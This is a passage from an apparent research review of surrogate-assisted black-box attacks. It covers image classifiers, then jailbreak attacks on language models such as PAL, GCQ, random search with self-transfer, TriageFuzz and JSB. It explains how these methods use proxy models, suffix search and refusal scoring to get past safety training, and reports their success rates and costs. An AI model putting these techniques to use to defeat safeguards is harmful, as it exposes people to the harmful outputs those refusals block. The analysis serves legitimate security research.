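To find out whether the surrogate was responsible for the low query counts, Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with SimBA, a query-only attack that takes similar steps but draws its directions from a fixed list. GFCS needed far fewer queries. They also gave SimBA a list of typical adversarial directions, collected in advance from a network's gradients, but it did no better than a list of simple wave patterns. A surrogate's advantage therefore seems to come from calculating a new direction for each image, and an attacker can't replace it with a general list of directions.

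*GreedyPixel* (2025) changes pixels one at a time, using the surrogate's gradients to choose which pixels to try first. This order took fewer queries on average than a random one, particularly for large images with a limited query budget.

These results don't fully answer Suya and colleagues' doubts, because P-RGF's tests were untargeted and Suya and colleagues' main tests were targeted. Lord and colleagues ran targeted attacks, and GFCS kept a clear lead. But they compared it only with another surrogate-based attack, so the result doesn't show how much the surrogate contributed.

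### Giving older attacks the same surrogates

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues overturned an earlier comparison between ODS-RGF and Square Attack. ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack that Tashiro and colleagues published in 2020, takes its search directions from random mixtures of a surrogate's class scores. Square Attack is a strong query-only method that changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that improve the score. When Tashiro and colleagues compared the two, ODS-RGF used fewer queries, but it had four surrogates while Square Attack had none.

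Suya, Suri and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest possible way. They made adversarial images on the surrogates, sent them to the target, and ran Square Attack on those that failed. They call the experiment preliminary, but the differences are large:

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
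| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Adding surrogates to Square Attack cut its queries by 95%. This is much stronger evidence for surrogates than the original comparison, in which ODS-RGF used only 46% fewer queries than Square Attack without surrogates and failed more often. But the result also undermines the case for ODS-RGF. When both attacks had surrogates, the older Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries. This makes it hard to attribute ODS-RGF's earlier lead to a better search.

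Square Attack had a 100% success rate with or without surrogates, so an attacker with a large query budget would gain no extra successes from using them. Saving queries would matter most to an attacker who can send only a few hundred per image.

Unequal tuning can distort rankings too. Lord and colleagues found that most of ODS-RGF's lead over P-RGF came from its default settings. When they gave P-RGF the same settings, its median on ResNet-50 fell from 62 queries to 16, compared with 33 for ODS-RGF. When they made the steps of SimBA-ODS, another surrogate-based attack, ten times larger, its median on VGG-16 fell from 117 queries to 15. Many of the gains that papers attribute to a new method are no larger than these, so a hybrid attack's lead over an older one is weak evidence that it is the better method unless the researchers tuned both equally well.

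### Attacks that see only labels

By 2022, score-based attacks already needed so few queries that there was little room to reduce the number further. Much of the newer work on surrogates concerns targets that return only a label. The usual measure is again the average size of the change to the image needed to fool the classifier, so smaller figures are better.

Earlier hybrid attacks of this kind tended to do well at first and then fall behind. Biased Boundary Attack, from 2019, uses a surrogate weight that its designers set by trial and error. In tests by Ma and colleagues on the classifier Inception-v4, it beat the query-only HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries, scoring 28.4 against 44.5 (lower is better), but fell behind after 10,000, at 14.2 against 11.7. The two attacks use different search methods, so the surrogate may not explain the whole pattern. Ma and colleagues' own method, Prior-OPT,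 sets the weight by measurement.

Prior-OPT's performance depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. After 2,000 queries, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate reduced the average change needed to fool ResNet-101, a larger model of the same design, from 21.2 to 7.1. For Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, the same surrogate reduced it only from 53.4 to 39.4, and after 10,000 queries it made almost no difference (9.9 against 9.6). Adding ConViT, which is closer in design to Swin, lowered the figures to 18.0 after 2,000 queries and 4.9 after 10,000. With five surrogates, they fell to 12.1 and 2.6. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can partly compensate by downloading varied models.

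Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, provide an even more useful comparison. Their query-only attack, ARS-OPT, uses momentum, which means that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. PARS-OPT is the same attack with surrogates. They also tested coarse versions of both, which draw their random probes from images of 56 by 56 pixels. These are the results for Inception-v4, with two surrogates in the hybrid versions:

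| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT, no surrogate | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| Coarse ARS-OPT, no surrogate | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Coarse PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 20.5 | 3.5 | 55.3 | 15.3 | 8.3 |

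In untargeted attacks, adding surrogates to the basic method reduced the change needed after 2,000 queries by almost four-fifths. But an attacker without surrogates could use CGBA-H, the best query-only attack in the comparison, which needed a change of 15.1. Using surrogates reduced that by about a third. After 10,000 queries the advantage was smaller, with 3.1 for PARS-OPT against 3.7 for QEBA, another query-only attack that searches in a coarser space.

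In targeted attacks, the surrogates helped only at the start. PARS-OPT was well ahead of every query-only attack after 2,000 queries, but after 20,000 the coarse version of ARS-OPT had reached 7.4, compared with 12.3 for PARS-OPT. Adding surrogates to coarse ARS-OPT made it slightly worse. Against Swin Transformer, coarse ARS-OPT led at every budget from 2,000 to 20,000 queries. In Ma and colleagues' targeted attacks on a vision transformer, whether surrogates helped after 20,000 queries depended on how the attack used them. The average change was 8.3 without a surrogate. Prior-OPT did worse, at 11.1 with one surrogate and 12.7 with two. Their simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, which weights all directions equally, did slightly better, at 8.0 with one and 7.5 with two.

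The surrogate and the target model may label the same region differently. Suppose the attacker wants "fox" and has found a direction from the cat photograph that leads to "fox" on the target model. The same direction may lead to "dog" on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues' attack then has to give the surrogate a different goal from the attacker's, so the surrogate's gradient may be a poor guide to the target model's "fox" region. Untargeted attacks largely avoid this problem because any wrong label will do.

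When an image classifier returns only labels, surrogates help an attack start quickly, but the attacker has difficulty detecting when they point in the wrong direction. Over a long search, these errors can waste more queries than the quick start saved. The idea that surrogates are most valuable where feedback is poorest is therefore only partly right for images.

### Surrogates trained on different data

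Most of these experiments gave the attacker an unusually good surrogate, trained on the same kind of images and with the same labels as the target. In the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, every attack that uses a ready-made surrogate to save queries assumes this overlap. They regard surrogates without it as more realistic for attacks on real APIs, because companies keep their training data secret, and they note that transfer attacks then succeed much less often. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) observes that many query-saving attacks still need either a surrogate whose attacks transfer to the target or extra training for the attack itself.

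Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the surrogate doesn't have to match the target exactly. Both involve CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions from the web rather than to sort them into a fixed set of labels. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP using only the labels it returned, with two ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if the change to the image stayed below a set size. The surrogates raised the success rate from 16.2% to 48.7% after 2,000 queries, and from 30.7% to 78.8% after 10,000. The second gain, 48 percentage points, is among the largest in this literature, but Xu and colleagues didn't report CLIP results for the coarse query-only version of the attack, which had been much stronger than the basic one on other targets.

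*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reversed the roles and used CLIP as the surrogate for an attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. CLIP produced a warm start for Sign Flip, an existing label-only search. This cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries, so the other half needed about 4,700 on average. A general-purpose open model can therefore be a good surrogate for a specialised classifier, although the attacker in this experiment knew which labels the classifier used.

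## Experiments on language models that reveal token probabilities

The first experiments with hybrid attacks on language models date from early 2024. Two groups, working at the same time, adapted a search method that needed the target's weights so that it could run through an API, using an open model in place of the missing weights. Their targets, all from 2023, were Meta's Llama-2-7B, the open Vicuna models and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the time, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the most likely tokens in a reply.

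One group also ran its attack without the surrogate, and the success rate fell from 48% to 26%. This is the most direct evidence that a surrogate helps against a language model. But the sample was small, and a query-only attack reached 100% on the same target within months.

### PAL and its control, RAL

Both groups started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a short suffix of tokens to a request that the model would refuse. It then changes the suffix one token at a time to lower a loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient gives only a rough estimate of which replacements would lower the loss. GCG therefore draws several hundred candidates from the replacements that the gradient ranks highest and runs each one through the model to see which lowers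 the loss most.

Only the gradient step needs the model's weights. In PAL, Sitawarin and colleagues moved that step to a proxy, Vicuna-7B. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Propose. The attacker uses the proxy's gradient to rank token replacements and draws 128 candidate suffixes from the top of the ranking.
2. Filter. The attacker computes the proxy's loss for all 128 candidates and keeps the best 32.
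3. Score. The attacker sends these 32 to the target and works out the target's loss from the probabilities it returns.
4. Keep the best. The candidate with the lowest target loss becomes the starting point for the next round.

The attacker also gets the first suffix from the proxy, by running an improved version of GCG on it beforehand. PAL thus combines a warm start, search directions and proxy filtering. It can also retrain the proxy on the target's answers, but the PAL figures below are for the version that leaves the proxy unchanged.

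The API gave probabilities for one token of the reply at a time, and only for the five most likely tokens, so scoring a whole intended opening of about 18 tokens could take 36 queries. At that rate, 25,000 queries would allow only 21 rounds. Sitawarin and colleagues saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the target's reply departed from the intended opening.

RAL is PAL without the proxy. In each round, the attacker makes 32 random replacements and sends them all to the target. The loss, scoring method and query budget stay the same, so comparing PAL with RAL nearly isolates the effect of the proxy.

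### The result on Llama-2-7B

Sitawarin and colleagues treated Llama-2-7B, a downloadable model, as a closed target by using only the information that OpenAI's API would have revealed. They chose it because earlier attacks had mostly failed against it. They ran each attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with at most 25,000 queries per request. Two of the researchers read the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply would clearly help someone achieve the harmful goal.

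PAL succeeded on 24 of the 50 requests (48%) and RAL on 13 (26%), a surrogate benefit of 22 percentage points. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 40 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. Both attacks faced the same requests, so a paired comparison would probably narrow this range. PAL also led by 38% to 10% on a second measure, whether the target produced the intended opening word for word, which makes it less likely that its lead was due to chance.

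It is harder to tell which part of the proxy's work produced the gain, because RAL lacks the proxy's warm start, gradients and filter, and Sitawarin and colleagues didn't remove these one at a time. If the warm start produced most of the gain, an attacker might get the same gain from a good starting suffix found some other way.

The proxy was also closely related to the target. The version of Vicuna used in the experiment is a further-trained Llama 2, so the two models share an ancestor. An attacker facing a closed model will rarely find an open one this closely related to it.

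PAL also did well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an actual closed model, succeeding on 78% of requests against the June 2023 version and 70% against the November version. However, Sitawarin and colleagues didn't run RAL on either version, to save money, so these results don't show how much the proxy helped. TAP, the only query-only attack in the comparison, is a relative of PAIR in which an attacker model writes and revises whole prompts. It succeeded on 80% and 58% of requests against the same two versions, using fewer than 30 queries per success on average, compared with 1,700 and 3,700 for PAL. Against Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests.

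### What a success costs

Sitawarin and colleagues report an average cost of $1.54 per successful PAL attack on Llama-2-7B and $0.60 per successful RAL attack. These averages exclude failed runs, which an attacker would also have to pay for. Each failed run used the full 25,000 queries, and RAL failed more often than PAL.

At January 2024 prices, 25,000 queries to the target cost $1.45, and running the proxy alongside them added $2.15 for a rented graphics processor. A successful PAL run took 10,700 queries on average. The paper doesn't give the figure for RAL, but RAL's cost of $0.60 implies about 10,300. These averages leave out failed runs. The paper doesn't give a figure that includes them, but it reports enough to estimate one for PAL. Its 24 successes at 10,700 queries each and 26 failures at 25,000 each come to about 38,000 queries per success.

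| | PAL | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Average queries in a successful run | 10,700 | about 10,300 |
| Queries per success, including failed runs | about 38,000 | about 82,000 |
| Cost of 25,000 queries | $3.60 | $1.45 |
| Cost per success, including failed runs | about $5.40 | about $4.70 |

The proxy halved the number of queries but saved no money, because running it cost more than the queries it replaced. The proxy costs the same whatever the API charges, so it would save money against a sufficiently expensive target. If the API had charged 28% more, PAL and RAL would have cost the same per success. At ten times the price, PAL would have cost about $25 and RAL about $47. Halving the queries also helps an attacker who is worried about detection or faces a limit on requests.

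### GCQ and exact strings

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) set a harder task than jailbreaking. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), has to make the target produce a particular harmful string word for word, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the target gives any harmful reply. The difference is like that between targeted and untargeted attacks on images. They used a set of 574 harmful strings.

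Hayase and colleagues tested pure transfer by optimising prompts on Vicuna 13B and sending them to Vicuna 7B, and none worked. When they kept the 13B model as a proxy but scored every candidate on the 7B model, the success rate rose to 38.8%. This took many queries, with up to 500 rounds of 512 candidates for each string.

The rise from 0% to 38.8% shows how much queries improve an attack that uses a surrogate. Measuring how much the surrogate helps requires a version of the attack without one, which Hayase and colleagues built. It replaces tokens at random and concentrates on whichever position in the suffix looks most promising.

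They compared this proxy-free attack with GCG on Vicuna 7B, giving GCG the target's own gradients. The proxy-free attack still needed about 30% fewer queries, partly because it chose positions better. When they added the same position rule to GCG and kept the gradients, GCG needed only half as many queries as the original. For every 100 queries that the original GCG needed, the improved search therefore took about 50 with gradients and about 70 without, so even perfect gradients saved only about 30% of the queries.

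These results suggest that the 13B proxy may have been worse than no proxy. The attack in the earlier experiment reached 79.1% with the 7B target's own gradients, about twice the 38.8% it reached with the 13B proxy's. If the proxy-free search is more efficient than GCG with the target's own gradients, it should easily beat GCG with the proxy's poorer gradients. Hayase and colleagues didn't compare the two directly, so this is an inference, but it fits the theory, in which filtering with a bad proxy is worse than random selection.

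The choice of query-only attack matters a great deal. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm and no gradients, produced only one of the 574 strings on Vicuna 7B with its default settings, so anyone who had used it as the control would have concluded that a proxy was necessary.

### GCQ on GPT-3.5

Hayase and colleagues also attacked a closed model, the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Their proxy was Mistral 7B, a base model with no safety training. In each round, they made 8,192 random changes, ranked them by the proxy's loss and sent the best 32 to the target. The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each in API fees, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

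The proxy explains only part of this result, which also depended heavily on the starting prompts. Hayase and colleagues began each search from a prompt built from the target string, which requires no second model. This prompt worked at once for 161 of the 574 strings (28%). The search then produced about 333 of the remaining 413 (81%) for at most 20 cents each. When they reran the first 20 strings with the proxy but from random starting prompts, only two succeeded within this budget.

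String length explained most of the failures. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings no longer than its 20-token prompt. On 39 longer strings where it had failed, it succeeded every time once the prompt's length and the budget were doubled.

Hayase and colleagues did not run the proxy-free attack on this model, so it is unknown whether the proxy was also essential. They tested that attack only on Vicuna 7B and two moderation classifiers, one of them OpenAI's.

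The proxy may have helped more here than in PAL, because GCQ filters much more heavily. Suppose one random change in 1,000 improves the attack. A random batch of 32 then contains an improvement only 3% of the time. PAL's filter chooses from 128 candidates. If those were random, they would contain an improvement 12% of the time, and even a perfect filter could do no better than that. PAL raises the odds by using gradients to choose its candidates. A pool of 8,192 random changes contains about eight improvements. If the filter has only a one in ten chance of keeping each of them, at least one gets through 57% of the time. A weak proxy can therefore be very useful when good candidates are rare and the attacker can rank thousands of them.

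Hayase and colleagues point out that a model without safety training, such as Mistral 7B, is unsuitable for a pure transfer attack. Because it has not learned to refuse, a prompt that works on it may not overcome another model's refusals. Mistral 7B could still rank candidates well enough for a hybrid attack to succeed. This matters for policy because attackers may not need an open model with the same safety training as the target.

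### How much gradients help

In text, gradients help only moderately, even when the attacker has full access to the target. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with GCG++, their improved version of GCG. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ produced the intended opening for 94% of requests when it used gradients and 78% when it drew candidates at random. Their breakdown of the attack's components gives 88% instead of 94% at the same point, which would reduce the gap from 16 points to 10. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached only 56%.

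Small details of the attack had about as large an effect as PAL's proxy. Correcting the format of the intended reply, for example, raised the original GCG's success rate from 56% to 76%.

A proxy's gradients at best approximate the target's, so they should add less than 16 points in a comparable search. PAL led RAL by 22 points. The two figures come from different budgets and measures of success, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the proxy's warm start or its filter accounted for a good part of PAL's lead.

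Sitawarin and colleagues also tracked both models' losses during PAL attacks on Llama-2-13B and found that the proxy's loss rose or stayed level as the target's loss fell. If the two losses really moved in opposite directions, choosing candidates by the proxy's loss would make the attack worse, yet PAL beat RAL. They attribute this pattern to the plots showing only the candidate with the lowest target loss from each round. Across all candidates, the two losses might still rise and fall together.

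The warm start may also explain the pattern, because an attacker who has already optimised the suffix on the proxy begins near a low point of the proxy's loss, where almost any change raises it. The filter can still be useful because it only has to rank the candidates within a batch correctly, but the attacker can't use the proxy's loss to judge the attack's progress. Across runs with different settings, the target's loss was lowest when the proxy's loss was moderate. When the proxy's loss was lower than that, the suffixes seemed to fit the proxy too closely.

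### Starting from earlier successes

The starting point matters so much in text that a warm start could be the most valuable thing a proxy provides. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) presents a way to get a good start from the target itself.

Andriushchenko and colleagues place the request in a handwritten prompt, which they had refined on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and add a suffix. Their attack then changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if it makes the target more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. The attack uses no surrogate or gradients. When the search succeeds on an easy request, the attacker starts from that suffix for harder ones, a technique they call self-transfer.

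They tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests per model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the success rate as they added each component.

| Target | Handwritten prompt | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

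On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer doubled the success rate, to more than twice PAL's 48%. The search used at most 10,000 steps per request, each testing one candidate. This is less than half of PAL's budget, but it excludes the queries needed to find the first successful suffix. The comparison isn't exact, because Sitawarin and colleagues judged replies by hand and used no handwritten prompt. But the gap is so large that PAL's result no longer shows that an attacker needs a surrogate for this target. PAL passes the first part of the test for open weights, because adding the surrogate improved the same attack, but fails the second, because a query-only attack did better.

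Self-transfer needs no open weights because every suffix comes from queries to the target. Suppose an attacker has 50 goals and a search from scratch succeeds on only five. A suffix from one of those five is a promising start for the other 45 because it has already worked on the target, whereas a suffix made on a proxy has worked only on the proxy. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw some sign of this difference within the Llama 2 family. Suffixes found on the 7B model worked to some extent on the larger models, but repeating the procedure on each model separately gave the best results.

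The method works only if it has at least one early success, which a proxy could help find, and if the suffix works on more than one request. Self-transfer raised the success rate only from 8% to 12% on R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG suffixes. A different handwritten prompt reached 90% on R2D2 without any search. GPT-4o also resisted the standard prompt, even with random search. A prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. On both models, adapting the prompt by hand increased the success rate far more than better search had.

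*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to GCG. It splits the search into a first stage that doesn't depend on the request and a second that does, so one long search can provide the starting point for many requests.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also observed that PAL and GCQ no longer worked on OpenAI's models, because the company had changed the API setting that both used to read probabilities. Their own search needed only the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, which OpenAI still provided. These probabilities varied between identical queries, which made the search less effective but didn't stop it.

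### Tests on newer models

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) is the closest thing to a later replication of PAL and RAL. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods on four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the much newer Gemma-4-26B, with the same compute limit for each method. For each of 15 harmful requests, they made three runs from different random suffixes and ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached.

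PAL had the best average rank, about 3, followed by GCG at about 4.5 and RAL at about 5. Differences of less than 1.48 could be due to chance, so PAL was significantly better than both, while RAL and GCG did not differ significantly. RAL was the best of the methods that used no gradients, ahead of GCQ's proxy-free search and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which was run here without its handwritten prompt or self-transfer.

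In this experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif used each open target as its own proxy, so PAL had perfect gradients and the results don't measure the benefit of a real surrogate. An attacker on a closed model would have an imperfect proxy and could expect a smaller lead over RAL, or none. On the other hand, the methods were given equal computation, not equal numbers of queries, so the comparison counts the computation of gradients against PAL without crediting it for any queries a proxy would save.

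In a separate experiment on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search method fixed and changed other parts of the attack. They measured how well a suffix found for one request worked on 100 others. Starting from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the typical score, although results varied widely between runs. Using the handwritten prompt of Andriushchenko and colleagues raised the score further, mostly because of the prompt itself rather than the search. Neither improvement requires open weights.

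*Claudini* (2026) tests proxy filtering on its own. It compares 33 existing attack methods, again with equal computation, on the task of making a model produce a random sequence of ten tokens. One of them, Probe Sampling, is GCG with a small second model that screens the candidates. Averaged over five models, it reached a loss of 4.10, compared with 4.43 for GCG (lower is better). It did better on four of the models and slightly worse on the fifth, but the results for each model varied so much between sequences that the difference may not be real. An improved version of GCG with no second model reached 3.43. As with images, a better search method helped more than adding a surrogate to a weaker one.

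Recent studies disagree about how well gradient-free searches perform. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that a random search called RAILS matches or exceeds gradient-based methods without a handwritten prompt. In *Claudini*'s benchmark, which includes RAILS, the twelve best existing methods all used gradients. Different tasks may partly explain the disagreement. A model can agree to a harmful request in many ways, and a random search needs to find only one, whereas *Claudini*'s benchmark requires the model to produce an exact random sequence of ten tokens. *Claudini* also removed jailbreak-specific features, and it cautions that a low rank in its benchmark doesn't make a method weak in practice.

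## Experiments on language models that return only text

Many APIs don't return the token probabilities that PAL and GCQ depend on, and much recent jailbreak research assumes the attacker sees only a reply's text. The main hybrid attack for this setting, TriageFuzz, succeeded on 84% of harmful requests to GPT-4o within 25 queries, compared with 61.5% for the best of three query-only attacks. The surrogate's contribution to that lead is uncertain because the TriageFuzz paper reports no results with the surrogate fully removed. Other query-only attacks have also reached high success rates from text alone.

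### What a refusal reveals

An attacker who sees only text cannot use token probabilities to measure how close a refused prompt came to working. *Steering Away from Refusal* reports that refusals share a highly consistent pattern of probabilities for the first token of the reply, so an attacker who sees those probabilities can measure progress by the distance from that pattern.

When a model returns only text, an attacker can compare prompts by sending more queries, but may need many of them. Suppose that 5% of small variations on prompt A would succeed, and none on prompt B. If the attacker tries ten variations of each, there is a 60% chance that all ten variations of A fail. The attacker then can't tell which prompt is better and may drop A.

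A surrogate can provide an estimate of the missing information. The attacker runs both failed prompts through an open model and measures, from its internal activity, how strongly each one resembles the prompts that such models refuse. This requires no queries to the target, but it helps only if the target and the surrogate refuse the same prompts.

### How TriageFuzz works

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) built TriageFuzz on this idea in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. The attack uses a surrogate (Llama-3.1-8B) and a separate attacker model (Vicuna-13B). In each round, the surrogate estimates which parts of the current prompt contribute most to a refusal, and the attacker model rewrites those parts in several ways. The attack sends all the variants to the target. If they all fail, the surrogate scores how likely each one is to be refused, and the next round produces more variants of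 those with low scores.

Every variant goes to the target, so this is not proxy filtering. The surrogate determines which part of a prompt to change and which failed prompt to continue from. The target's replies play a smaller role than in PAL. They show when the attack has succeeded, and the attacker model takes them as input when it writes the next variant, but no score from the target determines which candidates are kept.

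Chen and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used the safety classifier MD-Judge to decide which replies counted as successes. They compared it with PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, a query-only attack that repeatedly alters known jailbreak prompts. The table gives success rates on three commercial models after 10 and 25 queries.

| Target | GPTFuzz | TAP | PAIR | TriageFuzz |
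|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.5% → 52.0% | 40.5% → 58.0% | 49.5% → 74.0% | 68.0% → 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% → 5.0% | 32.0% → 52.0% | 38.5% → 61.5% | 50.0% → 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% → 3.0% | 3.5% → 24.5% | 6.5% → 28.0% | 47.5% → 80.5% |

TriageFuzz's lead is largest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest of the three commercial models for every attack. On six small open models, TriageFuzz averaged a 92% success rate after 25 queries, compared with 64% for TAP and 62% for PAIR. On Gemma-7B, one of these six, it needed a budget of 18 queries to reach 90% success, while the best competitor needed 62. Chen and colleagues did not test any closed model from 2025 or 2026.

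### How far models agree about refusal

Before building the attack, Chen and colleagues checked whether different models tend to refuse the same prompts. For each model, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful AdvBench requests from harmless prompts. They used the probe's output as the model's refusal score, ranked a new set of prompts by this score for each model, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was often close to 0.9.

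This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the test mixed harmful and harmless prompts. If half of the prompts were harmful, two models that ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one but ordered the prompts within each half at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. A correlation of about 0.6 within each half would be enough to raise the overall correlation to 0.9.

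TriageFuzz needs a narrower kind of agreement between the surrogate and the target. Its candidates are all variants of one harmful request, and the surrogate must pick the variants that the target is least likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not measure the correlation among such variants, though a value of 0.6 would still be very useful.

They ran a second comparison using only harmful prompts. For each model, they extracted the main direction along which its activations varied from prompt to prompt, and found that the prompts were arranged along this direction in nearly the same way in almost every pair of models. However, their published algorithm doesn't subtract the average activation first. Without that step, the main direction mostly reflects what all the prompts have in common, and almost any two models would look alike.

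Another possible problem is that the probe learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so its score may track how harmful a prompt looks rather than how likely the model is to refuse it. Models usually refuse prompts that look harmful, but a successful jailbreak is a harmful prompt that the model answers. If the score tracked only harmfulness, favouring low scores would tend to steer the search towards prompts that no longer served the original goal.

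One of the surrogates provides some support for this possibility. TriageFuzz worked about as well with Mistral 7B as with Llama-3.1-8B, although Mistral 7B refuses relatively little. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) lists a version of Mistral 7B as complying with 46% of HarmBench requests when asked directly, compared with 0.8% for Llama-2-7B. A surrogate apparently doesn't have to refuse much to be usable, which is consistent with GCQ's success with a proxy that had no safety training.

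Refusals can also come from a separate filter that some providers put in front of the target model. A surrogate that resembles the model may not resemble this filter. When Chen and colleagues screened prompts to the six open targets with Llama Guard, TriageFuzz's average success rate after 25 queries fell from 92% to 58%.

### What the surrogate contributes

The comparison with PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz can't settle this question, because TriageFuzz differs from them in several ways at once. It keeps a pool of candidates, divides its effort among them by its own rule, and gives the attacker model different instructions. The attacker model itself may differ too, since the description of the experiments specifies Vicuna-13B for TriageFuzz but no model for PAIR or TAP. With image classifiers, the result of a similar comparison didn't hold once researchers gave the older attack the same surrogates.

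Chen and colleagues also ran a closer test, comparing the full attack with a version called Uniform that ignores the surrogate's estimates of which words matter and picks the parts to rewrite at random. The full attack consistently did better on three target models with budgets of 10 to 25 queries. The researchers show the gap only in a chart and describe it as significant.

As Chen and colleagues describe it, Uniform switches off only the choice of position. The surrogate still scores the failed prompts and decides which of them to develop, so the test does not measure what the surrogate contributes through scoring and could understate its total value.

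Random positions are also a weak control, which could make the surrogate look more useful than it is. An attacker without a surrogate would ask the attacker model which phrases are most likely to cause a refusal, and a language model can probably make a reasonable guess from the prompt alone. In TriageFuzz, Vicuna-13B already helps choose the phrases, because it turns the surrogate's word-by-word estimates into complete phrases. If it could choose nearly as well without those estimates, the surrogate would add little, even though the full attack beats Uniform.

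Chen and colleagues also ran the attack with three different surrogates in turn, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral 7B. After 25 queries, the success rate on each target varied by only 2 to 4 percentage points between surrogates.

Some of this stability is a ceiling effect, because most of the success rates were around 90% or higher. After 10 queries the rates were lower and had more room to differ. On Llama-3-8B, they ranged from 42.5% to 52.5% across the three surrogates. Oddly, the lowest rate came from Llama-3.1-8B, the surrogate most closely related to the target. But no surrogate did consistently better than the others. Averaged over the six targets, the three success rates after 10 queries were 63.8%, 63.3% and 63.3%.

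Chen and colleagues conclude that TriageFuzz exploits refusal patterns that many models share. If that is right, almost any open chat model would work as a surrogate, and a policy of withholding one more from release would make little difference. But the results would look the same if the surrogate hardly affected the attack, since replacing it would then change little.

Shuffling the surrogate's scores would distinguish the two explanations. If success then fell sharply, the real scores must carry information that the three surrogates share. Uniform comes close to this test for the choice of position, and its lower success suggests that the surrogate helps there. Nobody has run an equivalent test for the scoring of failed prompts. The comparison of PAL with RAL is therefore still the closest to a clean measurement of how much a surrogate helps in attacking a language model, but it used a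 target that revealed probabilities.

### Finer judgements of the target's replies

An attacker can also extract more information from the text that the target returns. PAIR and TAP have a language model grade each reply, usually with a single overall score. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), an attack that uses a more informative judge. The judge, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of a written assessment. One call to Jev measures how far the reply engages with the request, how relevant and specific it is, and how much of the request it fulfils. JSB uses these scores to decide whether to refine a promising attempt or try a different approach.

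Tan and colleagues tested JSB, a query-only attack, on five open models with 100 requests each from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct collections. With 10 queries per request, JSB averaged 89.8%, compared with 79.8% for TAP. All the attacks used the same attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between TriageFuzz and PAIR.

Results on closed models were mixed. JSB succeeded on 78% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 67% for TAP, and on 66% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 62% for TAP. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the rates were only 19% and 15%, and raising the budget to 40 queries increased them to 31% and 25%. All three models are lighter versions, and Tan and colleagues did not test the developers' flagship models.

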